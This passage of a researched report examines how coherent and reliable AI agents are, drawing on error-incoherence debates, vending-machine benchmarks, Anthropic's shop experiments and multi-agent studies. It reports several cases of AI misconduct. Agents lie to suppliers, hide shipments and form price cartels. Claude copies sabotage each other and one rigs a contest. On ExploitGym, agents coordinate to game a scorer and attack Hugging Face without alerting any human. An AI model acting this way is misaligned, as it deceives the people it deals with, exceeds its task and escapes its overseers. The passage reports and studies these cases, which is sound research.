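Hägele and colleagues don't extend this reassurance to goals that developers train by mistake. A model can be biased because it departs from its training objective, or because the objective differs from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect the first kind of bias to shrink along with variance as models improve, so a badly chosen objective could come to account for most of the remaining error. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what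 the score was meant to measure. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 would be a problem of this kind.

### A reliable agent with a high score

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, replied in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper used "incoherent" in a technical sense but drew conclusions that require the ordinary sense. A third coding agent, which always passes test 1 and fails test 2 in one run out of ten, illustrates the difference.

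| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails test 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails test 1 in half its runs and test 2 in the other half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Fails only test 2, in one run out of ten | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.9 |

The third agent is by far the most reliable, and most people would also call it the most coherent, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. If an agent fails a test in a fraction *f* of its runs, its error on that test is *f*, its bias² is *f*² and its variance is *f* − *f*². Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *f*, which rises as failures become rarer.

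RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is above 0.999, but it almost never misses its target. If that target were harmful, the high score would not be reassuring. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an error-incoherence of 0, the lowest possible score.

An agent with high error-incoherence can still have a single lasting goal, and low error-incoherence doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal. When an archer's arrows scatter around a bullseye, all of the error is variance, and anyone watching can still tell what the archer is aiming at. A tight group to the left might mean that the archer is aiming at something else, or only that the bow's sight is bent. RobertM made a similar objection to the synthetic test, where the small models' bias came from a lack of skill.

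RobertM also thought the paper's abstract gave too much weight to the cases where larger models were more incoherent. Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post that accompanied the paper and revised the post, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein argued that companies are working hard to reduce their models' total error, but the paper is about the errors that remain. If those errors vary from run to run, a model that pursues an unwanted goal is less likely to pursue the same goal across many copies or over a long time. Another member of the team accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

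On model size, Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three kinds of evidence show a strong link between intelligence and incoherent errors. These are the synthetic test, with models of at most five million parameters, and the 2023 opinion survey. The third, the experiment with full-sized language models, had mixed results. RobertM's argument is stronger here, but all three kinds of evidence fit Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more systematic.

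They also disagreed about deceptive AI, which would behave well under observation and pursue another aim later. Sohl-Dickstein classed this as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is right once the system acts on its aim, but during a test it would give the answers the testers want, so they would record no bias.

One commenter who defended the paper explained why error-incoherence might still be relevant. Many people who worry about AI expect a model's skills to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a model should fail consistently, because it would skillfully pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, and it did so competently wherever the coin was. If capable models fail erratically, that is some evidence against the worry.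 The commenter thought this evidence extremely weak, which seems about right because the models mostly answered quiz questions and repaired software.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Sohaib Imran objected that the main finding is trivial. He argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, and there is no reason to expect them to cause more consistent misbehaviour, so the share of error from variance has to rise. This would follow if mistakes always varied from run to run, but they can also be consistent. If a task is impossible, every run fails it and the error-incoherence is 0. By the formula 1 − *f*, failing a given test more often lowers the score. The finding that failures were more scattered on the longer tasks is therefore not trivial, though its explanation is unclear.

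The correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent answers stands, but another critic pointed out that the questions could be causing it. On some questions, only one answer may look plausible after a short chain of reasoning, while a longer chain could support several. Short attempts would then agree with one another and long ones would differ, even if longer reasoning didn't make the model less stable. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because each question has its own set of short and long chains of reasoning.

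A third critic thought error-incoherence mixes three kinds of failure. An agent may receive an important instruction early on and lose track of it thousands of tokens later. It may never look for information it could have found with one tool call. Or it may have everything it needs and still choose badly, because its values are wrong for that situation. The critic expected lost instructions to explain most of the inconsistency in long runs, based partly on experience with coding agents that forget what a feature was for.

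To find out, the critic also proposed that researchers take failed runs and put the relevant instruction back into the input just before the bad decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had lost the instruction. If it doesn't, they could give it a chance to ask for more information. Any failures that remain after both changes would suggest that its values are the cause. This experiment would be useful, and it resembles the test of storage and use that Perrier and Bennett's argument suggests.

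However, the three kinds of failure don't correspond neatly to bias and variance. If compaction drops the same condition from every run, the agent breaks that condition every time, and the failure counts as bias even though the agent's values are fine.

### Repeated runs with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full decomposition on newer models, but several have run newer agents many times and measured their consistency in simpler ways.

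*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs by four models and counts how many different sequences of actions each used on the same task. The average was 2.3 sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Agents that kept to one or two sequences were generally right more often.

On hard tasks, however, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the automatic grader marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in unexpected wording, which leaves roughly 36 real errors. Newer models can therefore repeat the same mistake quite consistently. This is a reason not to assume that failures on hard tasks are usually random, but it doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because it covers only cases where a model's actions were already consistent.

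In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench from three models in two scaffolds. The overall score for one attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which attempt they counted. It still varied with the temperature at 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. Liu and Han also found differences between reruns.

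A small early difference can grow during a run. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares agents' steps with the path that successful runs usually take. One step off that path made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file may edit it and then spend an hour on the errors that the edit causes. This could explain why long runs differ more than short ones, even if the agent's goal, such as fixing a particular bug, never changes.

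In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), several models did 19 tasks ten times each. The order in which they used their tools was very similar from run to run, with an average similarity score of 0.87. The details they gave to those tools, such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages, were less similar, at 0.69, but such differences don't indicate a different aim.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that the order of actions varied more between runs. The agents tested chose similar kinds of action in each run but in different sequences, perhaps because the tasks left more room for choice. They also often failed tasks they had solved in other runs. The newest models were only modestly more consistent, and reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

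An agent that is consistent on one task may still behave quite differently on the next. Banerjee (2026) examined about 9,000 runs by six agents on software tasks in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*. Banerjee trained a model to predict from an agent's behaviour whether a run would succeed, then recorded which behavioural features drove each prediction. Banerjee counted an agent as consistent if the same features drove the predictions for most of its runs.

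Some agents behaved similarly each time they repeated a task but had no stable strategy across tasks. Others were consistent in both respects, and agents with similar success rates could differ sharply in these respects. An agent may have a stable goal without a stable strategy, just as a good programmer may approach a crash and a slow web page in quite different ways. But someone who had only watched an agent repeat one task would have had little basis for predicting how it would approach another.

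## Agents left running for weeks or months

Most of the tasks in those repeated-run studies ended within hours. Running a business is a demanding test of unity over time, because someone has to reorder stock, pay fees and answer complaints for as long as it is open. Andon Labs, a small company in San Francisco, has built many of these tests, first in simulation and then in real shops.

### A simulated vending machine

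*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2 to keep the machine where it is. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. A full run usually took five to ten hours of real time and about 25 million tokens.

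No single step of the task is hard. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies and sets each product's reference price, usual sales and price elasticity, which measures how strongly demand reacts to price. Suppose a can of cola has a reference price of $2, usual sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.50, or 25% more, sales fall by about 1.5 × 25% = 37.5%, to roughly six cans a day. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the range of products.

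The scaffold was a simple loop that gave the model the latest 30,000 tokens of history at each call. The model could save older material in a scratchpad or two kinds of database. A subagent did the physical jobs, such as moving cans from storage to the machine. The score was net worth, meaning all cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours.

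| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Sonnet's average covers very different runs. In its best run, it tracked the daily sales of each product, worked out that weekends were busier and kept the same routine throughout. In its worst, it sold nothing, and its $476 was the starting money minus twelve daily fees. Even with the same model, scaffold and task, one run was a poor predictor of the next.

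### How the early runs broke down

The breakdowns usually began with one small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its subagent to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the subagent reported an error. The agents tended to treat the error as a crisis instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have.

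In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. It announced that the business had closed, and when its account was still charged the $2 fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The scaffold kept sending an automatic reminder to continue the mission. The agent replied that no mission existed, and later that the business was impossible under the laws of physics.

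Other models failed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Haiku accused a supplier of keeping Haiku's money and sent legal threats with shorter and shorter deadlines, the last of them one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and began writing a story in which it despaired. While writing it, the model noticed the date on a delivery email, then stocked the machine and made some sales.

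At first, Sonnet's conduct made sense given its false belief, since someone still paying for a business they had closed might well complain. Similarly, many of the agent's wrong moves in the maze experiment would have suited the maze it seemed to represent. Sonnet's later messages are harder to explain by a false belief. They fit the view that a model continues whatever story its input contains, because by then the input consisted largely of the agent's own emergency notices.

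Backlund and Petersson found little sign that full context windows caused the failures. If a growing input had been the cause, sales should have stopped while the window was still filling. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after the window was full, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the window filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one.

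Nine averages are too few to show much, and a full context window could still do harm by pushing out an old message whenever a new one arrives. But the trouble usually started when the agent misread an email only a few days old. Sonnet took about 51 days to fill its window, so that email was probably still in the input. The notes didn't help much either, because Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back.

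### A simulated year with current models

Vending-Bench's successor runs for a full simulated year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries, trusted wholesalers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Agents are scored only on their final bank balance. They also have better tools for notes and reminders, and a context window of 69,000 tokens according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, so scores aren't directly comparable with those from the first version.

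These are average balances over five or six runs, as of mid-November 2026. The balances for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, and the rest come from Andon Labs.

| Model (grouped by family) | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
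| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |

In the first version, every model's average sales stopped before the run ended, and the models used their tools much less after about 120 days. The best current models use them steadily all year, but they still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. That figure is a calculation. The person who tried the first version ended with $844 after 67 simulated days.

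Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. Fable recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the bulk discounts, and it negotiated poorly, paying about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result, because Fable also had trouble with its memory.

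Fable's suspicions were partly right, since the published rules mention failing suppliers and refund demands. But its suspicions make its score hard to interpret, because an agent that spends the year guessing what an examiner has planned might run a real shop quite differently.

Other agents used deception to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how, on day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about a fifth lower than those it had really paid. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Grok 4.7 recorded in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This deception is evidence of a lasting goal, because it was a way to increase the balance that the instructions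 told the agents to maximise.

Some habits also lasted from one run to the next. In a version where several agents compete at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Both had the same instruction to make money, so the difference probably comes from training. Each model's consistency across runs looks like the kind of unity that shared weights could provide.

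### Claude's shop at Anthropic

The simulation led to Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It could search the web, change prices, keep notes, message customers on Slack, and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

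The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful goods, but it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave others away. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic also describes a lapse that bears on whether Claudius acted as a single agent over time. An employee asked why Claudius gave staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

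On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius sent a series of alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team.

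It recovered by making up another event. After working out that it was April Fool's Day, it wrote in its notes that security had met with it and told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to think it was human. It gave the staff this explanation and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or why it ended. The episode does show a weakness of relying on files for continuity, because the scaffold preserves false memories just as it preserves true ones.

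Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weekly losses had largely disappeared by the later months of the second phase, while the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, reminders, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. A separate agent called Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise.

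Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to follow a set of procedures. For example, before quoting for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic.

A supervising agent was much less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, which may be why it was also lenient with customers. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

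People kept intervening in the agents' decisions. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a suggestion from a colleague, Mihir. Claudius then seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one. It announced that Mihir had won the job, and the overseers had to give the post to Cash. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters took over a machine of their own. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

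### Longer leases in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, put the early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report in which the shop had no customers and was still losing money fast.

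In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the shop's lateness policy, forgotten it, and needed a reminder before acting. This fits Perrier and Bennett's distinction between a rule in storage and a rule in use. The policy, which may not even have been saved in a file, existed for months' worth of shifts without affecting how Luna managed the worker.

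It is also unclear whether Luna would remain a single agent after a change of model. One of the company's founders told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that the company would replace Luna's model whenever a better one came out. Luna would keep its name, its shop and presumably its notes, but the trained habits that connect one session to the next could change abruptly. Claudius has already gone through two such changes. If a later Luna is stricter with staff, an observer could call it the same manager who had reconsidered or a new manager who had inherited the files.

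These shops are more realistic than benchmarks because customers lie for fun, staff turn up late, and problems continue for months. But each shop is in effect a single run, so nobody knows what Luna would do if the experiment were repeated under the same conditions. Human help also hides some of the failures. Andon Labs legally employs the workers at Luna's shop and handles personnel matters, so Luna's worst decisions may never take effect. The company also has an interest in the publicity, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs.

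A newer test gave the agents no human help but was much shorter. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five real online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. All fifteen lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. Three days is too short to judge a business, and a ranking by profit can favor an agent that hardly pursues the goal.

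### Steadier goals, better memory or more structure

Most of Claudius's pricing errors favoured the customers. If it had simply been forgetting its instructions, its errors should have favoured the shop about as often. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the models act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius had a fairly steady preference, but one unsuited to running a shop. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern when they mainly broke the coding rules that conflicted with their trained values.

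The procedures made Claudius look up a price before it could offer a generous one, which did not require changing that preference. Adding Cash added a second agent with the same preference, and the leniency mostly continued in other forms. This is only weak evidence that outside structure was the main reason for the shop's recovery, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the prompts during the same months, and the customers grew tired of asking for discounts.

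Memory probably helped in the shop, where Claudius could now look up its costs and customers. The simulation gives less reason to think that adding memory is enough, given GPT-4o mini's results with a larger context window and the fact that Sonnet left its summaries unread. An agent has to consult the right record when it makes a decision, and a procedure can require it to do so.

In the simulated year, the models themselves account for more of the improvement. Grok's average rose from $35 to $10,537 between versions 4.3 and 4.7 on the same benchmark. Steady tool use all year suggests that the best models now keep working towards the goal. But they also find cheaper suppliers, and the final balance doesn't show how much of the gain comes from persistence and how much from skill at haggling. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the vending task to several sites, makes the same criticism of judging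 agents by final outcomes and scores parts of the work separately.

A simple program can also behave steadily without being intelligent. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes a Princeton University test in which agents run an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Most of the models went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them.

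## Systems made of many agents

When Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, the shop became a system of two agents. Other systems contain dozens or hundreds, and it isn't obvious whether to count such a system as one agent, several or none. As with a single model and its scaffold, the test is whether one set of goals and beliefs predicts what the system does. As List and Pettit argued, a company can pass this test even though its staff have their own goals. A crowd leaving a football stadium fails it, even though each person in the crowd is an agent. A program that uses one model call to translate an email and another to fix the spelling arguably contains no agent.

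### What each part can see

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent systems by which agents send messages to which others. In the simplest arrangement, independent copies work on the same task and a final step combines their results. The copies may have the same goal, but none has access to what the others have tried or found.

In a centralized system, an orchestrator divides the task and gives each subagent a part. In Anthropic's Research feature, for example, a lead agent plans a search and creates other agents to carry it out in parallel. The orchestrator has the user's request, but a subagent that starts with only its own instructions, as in Claude Code, may lack information about why its part matters or what the other subagents are doing.

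In peer systems, agents have no orchestrator and write to one another, sometimes on a shared board. Each agent can read what the others post but not their instructions or private reasoning, so it has to infer their goals from their messages. Hybrid systems have an orchestrator and also let subagents exchange some messages. At present, developers often write the agents' roles into the program by hand, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*.

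### Copies that fight and copies that agree

Agents that run on the same model share its trained habits but get their tasks from their inputs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes, locked one another out and disguised their own programs.

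How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies agreed to a performance contest between the three versions. In one, the copy working in the language Rust looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust. That copy won, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. Sharing the same weights therefore gave the copies similar ways of fighting and making peace, but not a common goal.

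Separate context windows don't keep agents apart either. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a pricing game, agents with instructions to maximise their own profits had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. (Not every Claude model does this. Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel in Vending-Bench.)

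Agents can act alike without acting together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players do best as a group by cooperating, but each can gain by betraying the rest. Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy in this game and defected at the same moment. This sharply reduced everyone's reward, which a system with one goal would have avoided.

### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (records of whole runs) from seven popular multi-agent programs. In one of these, ChatDev, the agents play the officers of a software company. The tasks were mainly programming and mathematics, and the models were mostly GPT-4o and others of its time. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

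Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted what went wrong without using a preset list of failures. Three annotators then refined the definitions of the failures until they applied them in nearly the same way. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the human experts 94% of the time in a check, and then labelled the full set.

The failures were of 14 kinds, in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The most common design faults were repeating steps (15.7%), failing to recognise that the task was finished (12.4%) and not meeting the task's requirements (11.8%). AutoGPT had much the same problems with only one main agent.

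The cases of misalignment show that a team can fail even when its agents' goals don't conflict. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app had information on the required username format but did not pass it to its supervisor, which did not request it and kept trying to log in until the task failed. Story-GPT's helper and the subagent that researched the wrong Harvard student had the same kind of problem. In ChatDev, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues let the chief executive agent make the final decision, the success rate rose by 9.4%.

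Agents rarely failed by ignoring their roles, which accounted for 1.5% of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts a larger collection of 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types, and stubborn refusal to revise a view is also among the rarest. Neither result is very surprising, since these programs give all their agents the same overall task.

Anthropic measured the information problem by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups shared one goal but often didn't act on what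 their members knew. Human committees make this mistake too, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

### When more agents help

The cleanest evidence on whether extra agents improve results comes from Kim and colleagues. They tested 260 combinations, running up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six tests, with the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. The table gives average scores on the two tests where the arrangement mattered most.

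| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent copies | About 55% | 17.0% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Peers | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Orchestrator, with messages between subagents | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effects on operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to divide well. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, arranging the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

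Adding agents lowered scores by an average of 0.3% across all six tests, and tended not to help once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call this threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of extra agents in 94% of their checks on two software tests. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) also gives a sceptical assessment, placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use several agents to serve a user.

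Kim and colleagues tested only how to divide a fixed amount of computation among agents, but developers often add agents in order to use more computation on a task. The scores also don't measure how far a team acts as a single agent. All the agents in the Minecraft team were trying to build the same wall, while the finance agents did well partly because they could work mostly independently.

In Anthropic's tests of how agents share work, up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a video game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, and most of their changes never made it into the game, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by working on separate files. Only those running on Sonnet 5 did a lot of work on shared files and still got most of their changes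 accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### The message board at OpenAI

In those experiments, someone had put the agents together on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some found a way to leave messages for one another. In about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

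Nobody had given the agents a joint task, but those that looked for help had a common interest in finding a general way to get a passing score on an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and these agents had usually received one of those targets.

After reading a paper about the test, the agents also came to share the belief that the scorer would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI ran no such check. They worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, and an observer who knew the real scoring rules would have expected them to submit those answers and stop. To predict the days of work that followed, including the attack, the observer would have needed to know what the agents believed.

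The agents' work was partly organised. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the newcomer. Agents used the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared files. When one agent asked permission to email a real researcher for access to data, another vetoed the request as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The system sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead, and another found that its work had been overwritten despite a HOLD.

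Some agents risked ruining their own chances to help the others by running experiments to learn about the scorer. Coordinators recruited agents that were close to the end of their budgets for this. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment and agreed again only under pressure.

METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

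| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to act mainly to learn about the scorer. Many had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face could help. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back on ethical grounds, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

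These figures are rough. The records were millions of tokens long for each agent, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model, and the rest ran on an unreleased one. METR warns that its AI readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed strangers' assignments so readily.

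### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be founding a religion about crustaceans, debating their own consciousness and writing manifestos against humanity. By 29 March it had about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). The paper also explains that nobody could tell from the site's data whether an account was autonomous or had a person behind it.

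Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 that had posted or commented. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered agents, an average of 88 each. A security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used timing to estimate how much of the activity people had prompted. OpenClaw, the scaffold behind these agents, wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will do so at odd moments. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

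coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the result is about 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the result is about 1.5. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

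Li also traced six of the most famous phenomena to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, and they posted so close together in time that one operator was probably running them.

Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, because an agent might also post irregularly if its computer was off at night. Li compared the timing with signs in the text, such as promotional language, and found the two unrelated. A shutdown of the site provided better evidence that timing is informative. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention.

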